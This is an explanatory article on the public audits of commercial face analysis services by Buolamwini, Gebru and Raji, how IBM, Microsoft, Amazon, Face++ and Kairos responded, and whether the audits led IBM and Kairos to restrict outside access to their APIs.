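# How IBM and Kairos restricted access to their face analysis services after public audits

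## Face analysis services and how outsiders could test them

Face analysis software estimates traits such as age or gender from a picture of someone's face. In the late 2010s several companies sold it over the internet, among them IBM, Microsoft, Amazon, the Chinese company Megvii (under the name Face++) and a much smaller firm, Kairos. In 2018 and 2019 researchers published tests showing that such services misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. The researchers had tested the services through the same kind of public access that IBM and Kairos later restricted. IBM removed face analysis from its public programming interface in September 2019, and by the end of October Kairos had put its own service behind paid plans.

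### Detection, analysis and recognition

*Facial Recognition Technologies*, a primer for non-technical readers by Buolamwini, Ordóñez and colleagues (2020), distinguishes three tasks in software that processes faces. Face detection determines whether an image contains a face, and where, which is enough for a shop that only wants to count its customers. Face analysis estimates attributes of a face, as when a camera in a shop shelf guesses shoppers' age and gender for marketing. Face recognition concerns whose face it is, and includes verification and identification. Verification compares one face with another, as when a phone checks that the person holding it is its owner. Identification compares one face with a stored gallery of faces, such as those of employees in a private office building, and returns either a match or "none of the above".

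The audits that preceded the IBM and Kairos decisions tested only gender classification, which is one kind of face analysis. They did not measure how often a system would match an innocent person to a police photograph. The audits are easy to misread because people often use "facial recognition" for both face analysis and face matching.

Face analysis software has to detect a face before it can estimate anything about it. A detector can miss a face or mistake a patch of background for one. When it misses a face, there is no gender estimate to be right or wrong, which affects how auditors count errors. In *Gender Shades*, the first of the audits, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) noted that the vendors they tested offered only two gender labels, female and male, and never documented whether these stood for gender identity or biological sex.

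### How vendors sell access

An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send the vendor an image and get a result back. The model, the trained software that makes the estimates, stays on the vendor's computers. To use it, a developer opens an account and receives a key, which is a string of characters. The developer's software sends the key with each request, or "call", so the vendor knows which account to serve and bill.

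IBM documented such a call for Watson Visual Recognition, the service from which it later removed face analysis. The developer's program sent the key with up to 15 images, or the web address of an image. For each face it found, the service could return the position in pixels, a minimum and maximum age, and the label MALE or FEMALE. Each estimate came with a confidence score between 0 and 1, but no explanation of how the model had reached it. According to the documentation, the method did not support general biometric face recognition.

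Vendors charge for calls in several ways and often combine them. Many offer a free tier of a set number of calls a month and charge for each call above it. *Amazon Rekognition reduces pricing of all Image APIs by up to 38%* (2021) listed the rates that AWS, Amazon's cloud computing arm, had charged until that November: 5,000 free images a month during an account's first year, then a tenth of a cent per image up to a million, with lower rates for larger volumes. The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, the photograph set used in the audits of 2017 and 2018, has 1,270 pictures. A new account could therefore run the whole set three times a month for free, and each run outside the free tier cost $1.27.

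Vendors also limit how fast accounts can make calls. Microsoft advertises 30,000 free transactions on its face service, but free accounts can make only 20 calls a minute, while standard (paid) accounts can make ten a second, according to its *Azure Face service quotas and limits*. At one photograph per call, 1,270 photographs would take about an hour on a free account and about two minutes on a paid one.

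Under a subscription, the customer instead buys a plan, usually monthly, that covers a certain amount of use. A service is behind a paywall if the vendor requires a plan before any use or after a short trial. Large customers tend to negotiate an enterprise contract with its own price and terms, and Microsoft refers buyers who want a quote to a sales specialist. Some customers use an on-premises version, a copy of the system that runs on their own servers. Microsoft, for instance, sells its image analysis both over the web and as a "container", a software package that customers can install on their own machines. An outsider with a web account cannot send test photographs to a copy on a customer's machines.

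In all these arrangements, the vendor deals with a developer, who builds the shelf camera or phone app and decides how to use the results. The shopper whose face the software analyzes has no account or contract with the vendor, and may not know that the analysis is happening.

Buolamwini and Gebru found no accuracy figures on existing gender benchmarks, and no mention of the training data, in the documentation for the Microsoft, IBM and Face++ services. Microsoft said its methods "may not always be 100% precise", and Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy in its terms. A developer who wanted to know how well a service worked on darker-skinned women would have had to test it.

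### The black-box audit

A black-box audit is a test of that sort by someone who can see a system's inputs and outputs but not its code or training data. The auditor starts with photographs for which the right answers are already known. Buolamwini and Gebru first looked at existing collections and found them badly skewed. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark of 500 public figures, darker-skinned women made up 4.4 per cent, or 22 people. With a group that small, a single mistake changes the error rate by more than four percentage points. They therefore assembled the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. About 270 of them are darker-skinned women. They chose parliamentarians because their identities are public and government websites post their photographs under permissive licences.

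The annotators then labeled each person's gender based on name, title and appearance, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type using the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point medical classification. Buolamwini and Gebru grouped the three lightest types as "lighter" and the three darkest as "darker", partly because judging skin type from a photograph can be off by one point. Combining the two skin groups with gender gives four subgroups.

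Once the photographs are labeled, the auditor sends each one to the API, stores the answer and compares it with the label. If a service returns confidence scores, as IBM's did, the auditor can set a confidence threshold and discard every answer that scores below it. This usually lowers the error rate, and the change can be large, so two honest tests of the same service on the same faces can produce different figures. Buolamwini and Gebru set no threshold and used whatever label the service gave.

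The last step is the count. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, a follow-up that repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos, worked with a subgroup error. For a subgroup S it amounts to:

err(S) = (faces in S that the service labelled wrongly) ÷ (faces in S for which the service returned a label)

The error gap is the difference in error rate between the worst-served and best-served subgroups. The highest error rate in *Gender Shades* was 34.7 per cent, for darker-skinned women, while no service exceeded 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. Guessing at random between the two labels would produce an error rate of about 50 per cent.

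The denominator leaves out every photograph in which the service found no face. Suppose an auditor submits 100 photographs of darker-skinned women, and the service finds a face in 90 of them and gets the gender wrong in 18. The subgroup error is 18 ÷ 90, or 20 per cent. If the auditor counted the ten missed faces as failures too, it would be 28 per cent. Leaving them out can skew comparisons when a service misses some groups more often than others. Some detectors perform poorly on people with darker skin, as Buolamwini and colleagues point out, so the formula may make a service look better on the faces it handles worst. The exclusion is still defensible because it separates analysis errors from detection errors, as long as nobody reads the result as the share of people whom the service fails.

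A black-box audit also reveals little about causes. It can establish that errors concentrate in one subgroup, but only the vendor can check whether they come from the training photographs, the design of the model or the cut-off between the two labels.

### The auditor as customer

Researchers had used a similar method on social media with sock puppets, which are invented accounts that behave like ordinary users. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) cites, as an example, a study by Bandy and Diakopoulos, who ran eight such accounts on Twitter and recorded how the range of sources and topics in each timeline changed. An auditor who tests a finished product this way often cannot tell whether a skewed result comes from the model or from another part of the product.

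An API removes much of that uncertainty. The auditor signs up and submits photographs as a developer would, and receives the results before any app has altered them. Raji and Buolamwini call this design a "carrier puppet" because the auditor imitates a developer, who would carry the service's errors to the people who use the finished app or are subject to it. The auditor needs only the access any customer has, and the vendor does not have to agree to the test or know about it. The auditor can also run the same photographs through several vendors' services and publish the results side by side.

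An auditor cannot test a function that a company does not offer. Buolamwini and Gebru chose Microsoft and IBM partly for their market share, and Face++ to see whether the pattern would differ for a company based in China. They could not test Google because it had no publicly available gender classifier at the time. Auditors still work from what is on the market. Ferreira and Valença (2026), in *Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives*, audited three commercially available services, Amazon Rekognition, Face++ and Google's Vision AI.

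Auditing a product without the vendor's consent carries legal risk. Raji and Buolamwini warn that auditors who use a product for something other than its advertised purpose may breach the company's terms of service, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), or the ethical standards of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists. Audits of face analysis raise further ethical concerns because photographs of faces are sensitive data. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) caution that a careless audit can add to the harms of the system under test.

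The CFAA looked like the most serious of these risks because it is a criminal law. Congress wrote it to combat hacking, but it also punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to a computer. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) recounts that for years many courts applied those words to people who were allowed to use a website but did something there that the owner had forbidden. On that reading, breaking a site's terms of service could be a crime. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), an audit of video recommendations, illustrates how easily a researcher can break such terms. YouTube forbids access by "automated means", and the audit used automated sock puppets. The same work cites a landmark court decision that lent such audits legitimacy, and in 2021 the US Supreme Court, in *Van Buren v. United States*, narrowed the offence to people who enter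 parts of a computer that are closed to them. Neither decision helped Buolamwini and Gebru, who ran their tests in April and May 2017.

An API auditor probably faces less legal risk than someone who runs sock puppets, because the account can be in the auditor's own name and is meant for submitting photographs. But the terms of service are still a contract, regardless of criminal law, and a vendor that dislikes a test can close the account without going to court.

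A vendor can limit outside testing without singling out auditors, because it controls the only access to its service and can change the price, terms or functions for all customers at once. IBM had already done this on a small scale. Until 2 April 2018, its face service could return the name of a person in a photograph along with estimates of age and gender. IBM removed the names from the response that day, so outsiders could no longer use the API to check how often the service named the wrong person.

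## The audits of 2017 and 2018 and the vendors' first answers

Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, was building an art installation that let people move colored patterns on a wall by moving their heads. Its commercial face-tracking software did not work reliably on darker-skinned users, so her team had to ask a lighter-skinned member to demonstrate it, according to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*. Buolamwini, who is Black, later ran her profile picture through four face analysis demonstrations. Two found no face and two got her gender wrong, she recounts on her project page with Timnit Gebru, then a graduate student at Stanford. She and Gebru needed a larger set of faces to find out whether the trouble came from her particular features or affected a whole group of people.

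### The photographs and the first results

The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark covers the parliaments of Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Buolamwini and Gebru picked countries where women hold a large share of the seats and where most people's skin is quite dark or quite light. The set contains 271 darker-skinned women, 318 darker-skinned men, 296 lighter-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men. By comparison, 86 per cent of the people in Adience, a 2014 benchmark for gender and age classification, have lighter skin.

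Buolamwini and Gebru labeled skin type instead of race because people who identify as Black in the United States vary widely in skin tone, so a benchmark could include many Black Americans and still have few dark-skinned faces. Racial categories also differ between countries and change over time. But the Fitzpatrick scale, which they used to label skin type, is skewed toward lighter skin. Three of its six types can apply to people seen as White, which leaves coarse divisions for the rest of the world.

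The photographs are official portraits, which are easy to analyze because the subjects are cooperative, the light is fairly steady, and the faces are neutral or smiling. Buolamwini and Gebru expected error rates to be higher on less controlled pictures.

All three services had their highest error rates for darker-skinned women. Microsoft's service mislabeled 20.8 per cent of them as men, Face++'s 34.5 per cent and IBM's 34.7 per cent. If IBM's service found every face, it mislabeled about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women. For darker-skinned men, the error rates were 6.0 per cent at Microsoft, 0.7 per cent at Face++ and 12.0 per cent at IBM. In the same order, they were 1.7, 6.0 and 7.1 per cent for lighter-skinned women and 0.0, 0.8 and 0.3 per cent for lighter-skinned men. For women with the darkest of the six skin types, two of the services had error rates of about 47 per cent, only slightly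 better than random guessing.

Overall accuracy alone would have hidden most of the differences between groups. The services were right 87.9 to 93.7 per cent of the time, but darker-skinned women, who made up about a fifth of the test set, accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the mistakes.

Buolamwini and Gebru define the error rate as one minus the "positive predictive value", which normally means the share of "female" answers that are correct. Their numbers are consistent only if the term means the share of women whom the service labeled correctly. The error rate is therefore the share of people in each subgroup whom the service mislabeled, and the misnamed term does not affect the findings.

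A more serious worry is that skin type and continent nearly coincide in the benchmark. Only about 19 of the 609 European parliamentarians have darker skin. The European portraits also tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose, so photo quality might have caused the differences in error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa separately, where one parliament's website supplied consistent portraits of 346 darker-skinned and 91 lighter-skinned people. Error rates were still highest for darker-skinned women, at 23.8 per cent for Microsoft, 36.0 for Face++ and 33.1 for IBM. Microsoft's service made no mistakes on anyone else.

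The South African check suggests that photograph quality is unlikely to explain most of the difference, although it includes only about 27 lighter-skinned women. It does not show that skin color itself is the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may be associated with facial shapes, or with norms of gender presentation, that were rare in the vendors' training photographs.

### Telling the vendors, then the public

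The researchers followed a procedure much like coordinated vulnerability disclosure in computer security, in which someone who finds a flaw in a product tells its maker privately, allows time for a response and then publishes the flaw along with any fix. On 19 December 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru sent their paper, without the company names, to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the maker of Face++. (The project page gives the date as 22 December.) The New York Times reported the findings on 9 February 2018 and linked to the published paper, which named all three companies. Buolamwini presented the paper at an academic conference on 24 February, along with IBM's results for its updated service.

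Some earlier audits had kept vendors anonymous, and others had examined a single company. Raji and Buolamwini argue that an anonymous audit creates no public pressure, and that an audit of one company creates no pressure from competitors. If an audit names several vendors and one fixes its product, the others look worse.

In its first answer, IBM wrote that it had been working for nine months on a new version of its face analysis, trained on different data, and would release it within weeks. Microsoft said it had already taken steps to improve accuracy and was investing in research on bias. By 6 February, Buolamwini had not heard from Face++.

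All three vendors then released new versions: IBM 66 days after 19 December, Microsoft 189 days after and Face++ 190 days after. Microsoft's date matches press coverage. *Microsoft Improves Biased Facial Recognition Technology* (Corbett and Vanian, 2018) reported that the company had announced its improvements on Tuesday, 26 June.

IBM's speed is weaker evidence of the audit's influence than it might seem, because the company had apparently started work before it could have seen the results. Nine months before February 2018 was May 2017, when Buolamwini and Gebru were still running their tests. Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson, told MIT News that the new model "isn't specifically a response to her paper". He said it had a different neural network and half a million images with "balanced types". But he also said that IBM had chosen to address Buolamwini's questions directly,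 including her benchmark, and both IBM and Microsoft referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. The audit probably influenced what IBM measured and publicized more than it prompted the engineering work. Microsoft's statement gave no dates, so its "steps" could have begun before or after December.

### The retest of August 2018

On 21 August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the new versions and through two services the first audit had left out, Amazon's and Kairos's. They chose Amazon because it was promoting face recognition to police, and Kairos because it had commented publicly on the first audit. Until then the researchers had not given the benchmark to any company or released it to the public.

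The table gives errors in per cent and error gaps in percentage points. The overall errors for IBM, Microsoft and Face++ are the 2017 figures minus the reductions that Raji and Buolamwini report.

| Service | Error for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error gap, May 2017 | Error gap, August 2018 | Overall error, August 2018 | Days to new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
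| IBM | 34.7 | 16.97 | 34.4 | 16.71 | 4.4 | 66 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.52 | 20.8 | 1.52 | 0.5 | 189 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 33.7 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 190 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 | not tested | 22.5 | 6.60 | – |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.37 | not tested | 31.37 | 8.66 | – |

Microsoft's service now mislabeled about four of the darker-skinned women, and IBM's about 46. In a group this size, chance alone could shift IBM's error rate by four or five percentage points either way, far less than its fall from 34.7 to 16.97 percent. IBM updated its service fastest of the three companies, but its error rate for this group improved the least.

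Overall error also fell, by between 5.7 and 8.3 points, so the gains did not come from worse results for other people. The retest also weakened the common excuse that poor photographs caused the errors. Cameras often expose lighter skin better than darker skin, and Buolamwini and Gebru had discussed poor exposure as a possible source of error, but the retest used the same photographs and error still fell. Buolamwini argued that the improvement disproved the idea that physics was the core of the problem, the trade news site Biometric Update reported in *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*.

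Amazon and Kairos made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men, so each company's error gap equals its error rate for darker-skinned women. Buolamwini said in Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019) that the researchers had not expected to find Amazon a year behind its competitors.

### IBM's 3.46 per cent

According to *Less biased facial recognition?* (2018), IBM was telling the public in June 2018 that it had cut the error rate of its face analysis nearly tenfold. That claim probably rested on IBM's own replication of the audit, in which the new version mislabeled 3.46 per cent of darker-skinned women, almost exactly a tenth of the 34.7 per cent in *Gender Shades*. Raji and Buolamwini found an error rate of 16.97 per cent for the same subgroup, about half the *Gender Shades* figure.

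When Raji and Buolamwini looked into the discrepancy, they found that IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99 per cent. They had followed the rule from the first audit and accepted whichever label had the higher score, however low.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a service labels 270 darker-skinned women and gets 46 wrong, an error rate of 17 per cent. Suppose also that 100 of its answers score below the threshold, including 40 of the 46 mistakes. Discarding those 100 answers leaves 170, of which 6 are wrong. The error rate falls to 3.5 per cent, but the model has not improved, and 100 women get no usable answer.

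A shop that leaves the gender field blank whenever the service's confidence is low would see an error rate closer to IBM's, while an app that stores every label would see the auditors' figure. But IBM's figure means little without the share of women whose answers it discarded, which could be large. In the 2017 test, IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned men and women but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. With scores like those, a 99 per cent threshold removes darker-skinned women's answers more often than other people's. The measured error gap then narrows while the service classifies fewer darker-skinned women. The new version may have produced a different spread of scores, so an audit that uses a threshold should report how many answers it discarded for each subgroup.

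The threshold may not explain the whole difference. IBM rebuilt the benchmark from the published description, so its photographs may not have matched the originals exactly. It also ran its test months before the retest. Applying the 99 per cent threshold to the August answers would show how much of the difference the threshold explains.

Outsiders could establish even this much only because IBM still let any developer call the service in August 2018. A careful reader of IBM's results could have spotted the threshold, but could not have worked out from them what the error rate would have been without that threshold. If the API had been closed, Raji and Buolamwini could have questioned IBM's method but would have had no figure of their own to compare with IBM's 3.46 per cent.

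*Note to Press* (2019), from ITIF, a technology policy think tank critical of the retest, compared IBM's 3.46 per cent with the "16.97 percent reported in the initial study". The 16.97 per cent figure came from the retest, after IBM's update. The initial study had reported 34.7 per cent for that group.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the retest. The day after the paper and the first press article appeared in January 2019, Matt Wood, general manager of artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, called the work "misleading" in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

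Wood mainly objected that the researchers had tested face analysis but drawn conclusions about face recognition. He wrote that the two features use different technology and training data, so errors in guessing gender do not show how often the system would match a suspect to the wrong person. ITIF criticized the press for the same thing and added that police do not use such software to determine the gender of people they meet.

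Buolamwini answered that police can use an estimated gender to narrow a search. In May 2019 she told a committee of the US House of Representatives that recognition is one of several face analysis tasks, and that rules covering only recognition would miss other harms, such as profiling by skin type (Buolamwini 2019, *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*). About 45 researchers signed an open letter saying that Wood and a colleague had "misrepresented the technical details" of the work, as reported in Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon's Rekognition*. The signatories, who included the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS, wrote that bias in one kind of system "is cause for concern in the other".

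Wood was right that a 31 per cent error in gender classification cannot be converted into a rate of false matches. Raji and Buolamwini later cautioned against inferring better recognition from better gender classification. Independent evidence for concern about recognition came in 2019, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms and found that false matches in one-to-one comparison were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. But Amazon also sold gender classification, and distinguishing it from recognition did not make it more accurate.

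The distinction also weakens part of Wood's own evidence. He reported that Amazon had compared photographs from parliamentary websites with a set of a million images and got no false matches at a 99 per cent threshold. That was a test of face recognition, which the retest had not measured. It also left out how often the system missed a true match, which happens more as the threshold rises.

Wood's second objection was that the researchers had used an old version. They ran their test in August 2018, and Amazon made what it called significant improvements that November, two months before publication. Kairos had updated its service in October. By the time the results were published, both companies had replaced the versions that produced the errors. Buolamwini replied that some customers go on using older versions, and asked how many had adopted the new one, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini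 responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. Her question is fair, but it only partly answers the objection, because a customer choosing a service in January 2019 would have wanted to know about the current version. Any audit that takes five months to publish is open to the same objection. The remedy is to repeat the test, which at Amazon's prices cost little more than a dollar.

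The dispute over thresholds resembled the one with IBM. Amazon's documentation, as ITIF quotes it, recommended a threshold of 99 per cent or more wherever a wrong classification could harm the person in the picture. Wood wrote that he did not know what threshold the researchers had used. Buolamwini pointed out that a system can be confident and wrong, and cited NIST research that users of face analysis often keep the default settings. The sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, one of Amazon's few publicly known police customers, told a reporter that it did not set or use a confidence threshold. Its remark shows that customers may not follow a recommendation in the documentation, but it is not evidence about gender classification, because the office was using Rekognition to find leads by matching faces.

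The auditors' rule of counting every label also had a practical reason. In 2017 only IBM returned confidence scores with its gender labels, so Buolamwini and Gebru could not have applied the same threshold to Microsoft and Face++. The rule treated the vendors alike, and keeping it in 2018 made the two rounds comparable. But it also meant that the retest did not measure Rekognition as Amazon advised customers to use it in sensitive cases.

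Amazon also reported testing the new version's gender classification on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and finding no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. That set was much larger than the researchers' 1,270 portraits, and the update may well have helped. But Wood's post included no error rates, photographs or skin types. Buolamwini and Gebru had avoided ethnic labels such as "African American" because each covers a wide range of skin tones. Even if Amazon's result was correct, the service could therefore still have had a problem with the darkest-skinned women. Wood said Amazon had been unable to reproduce the researchers' results and that they had not accepted its offers to collaborate.

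As well as discussing the method, the open letter called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. Amazon did not agree until 2020, and then only to a temporary pause.

### Limits of the comparison

Raji and Buolamwini studied whether publicly naming companies makes them fix their products. The table shows that the three vendors named in 2018 improved sharply, while the two vendors new to the audit had errors like those the named vendors had shown a year earlier. Raji and Buolamwini conclude from this contrast that the audit improved the products it targeted much more than those it did not.

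Nobody had run the benchmark on Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so the contrast is only suggestive. Kairos's error of 22.5 per cent could have been a large improvement on its earlier figure, or no improvement at all. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they cannot judge the two companies' rate of progress. Kairos is also an awkward comparison because it was following the debate. Biometric Update reported that its chief executive later told the New York Times that the research had inspired the October update.

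The design also does not separate the effect of publicity from the effect of information, because Microsoft, IBM and Megvii received a detailed account of their errors seven weeks before the press coverage. To measure the effect of naming alone, the researchers would have needed a vendor that received the same account but was not publicly named.

Raji and Buolamwini also note that the vendors may have tuned their systems to the benchmark, which makes the size of the improvements uncertain. The vendors did not have the original file, but the paper described how to rebuild it from public websites, and IBM had done so. A vendor that added many parliamentary portraits to its training data could do very well on this test but improve much less on photographs from a phone or a shop camera, and the August results would not reveal the difference. Raji and Buolamwini recommend testing on a separate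 set of photographs with a similar balance of skin type and gender.

Repeating the original test has since become harder. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, no longer supplies the benchmark because European data protection law now covers many of the photographs. In *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, the League announced the release of the answers the three services returned for the 2018 paper. Researchers can use those answers to recount the old errors, but to test a current service they have to collect their own photographs.

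## Kairos replaces free access with paid plans

Kairos was far smaller than the other audited companies, and its sales depended on developers trying the service before paying. Brian Brackeen founded the company in Miami in 2012. When it opened its face recognition API in November 2013, Kairos promised developers that their first 500 transactions each month would always be free. In July 2014 it cut some prices by up to 80 per cent and let free accounts manage several galleries of faces, which only top-tier customers could do before. In November 2016 Kairos made age and gender estimates available to all face recognition users, according to its *API Changelog*.

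The free calls were meant to lead developers to paid plans. Biometric Update's *Inside Kairos acquisition of emotion analysis firm IMRSV* described how developers experimented at no cost, then paid for a plan and for their usage. In a 2017 comparison with its competitors, Kairos still advertised the service as "free to test and tiered to scale with customer growth".

### The founder's response to *Gender Shades*

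Brackeen, the Kairos founder, responded to the first audit within weeks in a post on the company's website. He wrote that the concern about bias resonated with him "very personally as a minority founder". He blamed the errors on training photographs that lacked variety and predicted that more diverse ones would close the gap. He also proposed that the industry adopt a "bias standard" for the data it collects, trains on and tests with, and he invited Buolamwini and her team to help establish it.

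But he called headlines such as the New York Times's "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy" sensational and dangerous. His post gave no error rates for Kairos's own service, which the first audit had not covered.

In mid-2018 Kairos closed its Diversity and Ethnicity App, a public demonstration that guessed ethnicity from photographs. Millions of people had used it. Kairos explained in *Karios retires diversity recognition app* that news about Amazon's Rekognition had drawn attention to bias, and that it knew its own app gave some users inaccurate and possibly offensive results. But developers could still get ethnicity estimates through the API.

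Kairos also refused to sell to governments or their contractors. It turned down Axon, which makes body cameras for police, according to Biometric Update's *Kairos refuses contract to provide Axon with facial recognition system*. The policy set Kairos apart from Amazon but excluded it from a large market. In a late 2018 comparison of vendors, Kairos acknowledged that the policy made it harder to grow.

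### A new algorithm under new management

Kairos pushed Brackeen out in late September 2018, about a month after Raji and Buolamwini tested its service. Melissa Doval, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. Biometric Update's *Kairos launches self-hosted facial recognition API amid legal turmoil* reported that the company sued Brackeen on 10 October, alleging expense violations and a breach of his duties to the company, and that he called his removal a "classic coup".

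Five days after filing the suit, Kairos released a new algorithm and an on-premises version. Doval later said the research had inspired this October update. She probably meant the first audit more than the August test, because the test took place only eight weeks before the release, and Raji and Buolamwini did not publish their results until January 2019.

Work on the new system had begun earlier. Moore (2023) wrote in *AI Frontiers* that his team had designed it from scratch since he joined Kairos "earlier this year". The post is dated October 2023, but it calls Doval the interim chief executive, so Moore must have written it in late 2018 or shortly afterwards. He wrote that Kairos also had a commercial reason for the rebuild, because it had licensed much of its core technology from other vendors since 2012 and had always wanted its own.

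Moore also said that, to address bias, Kairos was collecting faces from several continents and using them to generate artificial ones, so that 10,000 real photographs could yield 500,000 new images. The company had also partnered with Untangle, a Singapore startup whose software shows which parts of an image a model relies on. Such a tool can help a vendor find out why its software misses a face, which a black-box audit cannot do. But customers would learn of Untangle's findings only if it or Kairos published them. Moore promised to share results in a later article.

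The changelog records another update on 20 February 2019, which Kairos said significantly improved face detection and matching "for all faces". The entry gives no error rates and does not mention gender classification, the function that Raji and Buolamwini had tested.

### What is known about the paywall

In *Saving Face*, Raji and colleagues wrote that Kairos "began putting its services behind an expensive paywall following its inclusion" in the retest. They cited the company's pricing page, which they had read on 31 October 2019. The page could show what Kairos charged that day, but not when the prices took effect or why. "Following" means only that the paywall came after the retest, but they present it as an example of how audits have "made institutions wary", which implies that the audit was at least part of the cause.

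They did not quote any prices, and what Kairos charged in October 2019 remains unknown. Later lists give a rough idea. RecFaces' *15 of the Best Face Recognition APIs in 2021* put Kairos's paid plans at $19 to $499 a month. RecFaces sells competing software, and its list is inconsistent. The entry on Kairos mentions only paid plans, but the summary table labels the service "freemium", meaning a basic version is free. Blue Whale Apps' undated *Top 16 Facial and Image Recognition APIs* gives the same price range in similar wording, so the two lists may share a source. The Blue Whale Apps list mentions free plans for many of Kairos's competitors but none for Kairos.

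Neither list gives the number of calls each plan included, so it is hard to judge whether "expensive" was a fair description. A $19 monthly plan would be cheap for a research group that needed it once, but costly for a student who had been using the service for free.

Kairos's *Your Questions Answered*, also undated, describes the paid plans in more detail. Every plan for the web service started with a free trial, open to new customers who gave a credit card number. After the trial, customers paid a flat monthly rate plus a small fee per transaction. In Kairos's example, a customer who signs up on 5 August and completes the trial receives a first bill on 19 August, which implies a two-week trial. If these terms already applied in October 2019, an outsider could still have tested the service briefly without paying.

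It is also unknown when free access ended. The changelog, which records changes as small as a new parameter, has no entry for it. The best evidence comes from an outside developer, Carsten Schwemmer. On 14 May 2018 he released *facerec*, a package that let people call the Kairos API from R, a programming language popular with statisticians (Schwemmer (2018), in *facerec*). In his guide to the package, he told users that Kairos offered a free plan and explained how to sign up for it.

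Schwemmer then added a notice to the *facerec* project page saying that, as of July 2018, the API still returned ethnicity estimates, but "it also seems as if they will not provide free access anymore". In another version of the page, he said he would stop developing the package until Kairos issued an official statement.

If Schwemmer was right, Kairos was preparing to end free access, or had already ended it, before Raji and Buolamwini ran their test on 21 August. But his wording is cautious, and he did not explain what gave him that impression. The August test does not show whether the free plan still existed, because the researchers could have used a trial or a paid account. Kairos may also have decided on the change in summer 2018 and carried it out much later. The free plan could therefore have ended at any time between about July 2018 and October 2019.

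### The audit or the need for money

Kairos was short of money for much of this period. It got through January 2019 on $500,000 of bridge financing while it looked for a larger investor. In February, E. Jay Saunders, the head of a regulation technology company in the Turks and Caicos Islands, invested $4 million and became executive chairman. Doval, by then the permanent chief executive, described herself as "the CEO who kept the lights on" in Biometric Update's *CEO reaffirms ethical commitments as Kairos secures $4 million*. She said revenue was the top priority for 2019, partly because it would make the company more attractive to future investors.

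She also wanted to change what Kairos sold. Until then, she said, it had been "more of a developer tool, like a cog in the engine". She planned complete products, starting with identity checks for dating and gambling businesses. In July 2019 Kairos (2019) announced a camera system for shops that estimated customers' age, gender and emotions, starting at $99 a month. Free calls can lead developers to build something and later pay for heavy use, but they are harder to justify for a company that sells finished products and needs income within the year.

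The on-premises version also fits this commercial plan. *Introducing the Kairos On-Premises Face Recognition API* (Virdee-Chapman, 2018) presented it as a response to customers who wanted to keep data on their own servers, avoid network delays and comply with European data protection law. Kairos had started the work earlier in 2018. Outsiders could not reach the copies installed on customers' servers, but Kairos's reasons for building the product had little to do with auditors.

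In April 2019 Kairos renewed a partnership with RapidAPI, a marketplace where more than 500,000 developers could find and subscribe to APIs. The deal included a usage plan exclusive to RapidAPI's users. Biometric Update's *Kairos renews RapidAPI partnership with new usage plan for developers* quoted Virdee-Chapman as calling developers "Kairos' lifeblood", and Kairos said the partnership would bring its software to a wider audience. Kairos would have had little reason to advertise its software to so many developers if it wanted to keep outsiders from examining it. The deal makes more sense as an attempt to find developers who would pay.

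It is still plausible that the audit influenced the decision. Kairos marketed itself as the ethical vendor, so a published error rate of 22.5 per cent for darker-skinned women was more embarrassing for it than for a company that made no such claim. It had also withdrawn the ethnicity app from the public over bias. A manager who remembered that might well have seen free API access as another way for outsiders to generate bad publicity.

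In September 2019, IBM restricted access too, but Amazon, Microsoft and Megvii kept offering free use. Amazon had a higher error rate than Kairos and received far more hostile attention, yet it still offered new accounts free image analysis in 2021. Microsoft still offers free calls, and RecFaces listed a free version of Megvii's Face++ in 2021. An audit was evidently not enough to make a vendor end free access. Amazon and Microsoft could pay for free calls out of much larger businesses, while Kairos had just come close to running out of cash.

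Kairos also kept using gender classification after the audit, since its shop camera depended on it. The company may have been confident in its new algorithm. But a camera with its own dashboard is harder for outsiders to test than an API, so Kairos may instead have preferred to sell gender estimates in a form that fewer people would check.

How much the audit could have contributed depends on when Kairos ended free access, and that date is missing. If it was in July or early August 2018, the retest cannot have been the cause, although *Gender Shades* and the controversy over Amazon could have contributed. If it was after January 2019, Kairos faced both bad publicity and pressure to raise revenue, and the order of events does not show how much each contributed. An archived copy of the pricing page from late 2018 would narrow the possibilities, but only someone who took part in the decision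 could explain the reasons for it.

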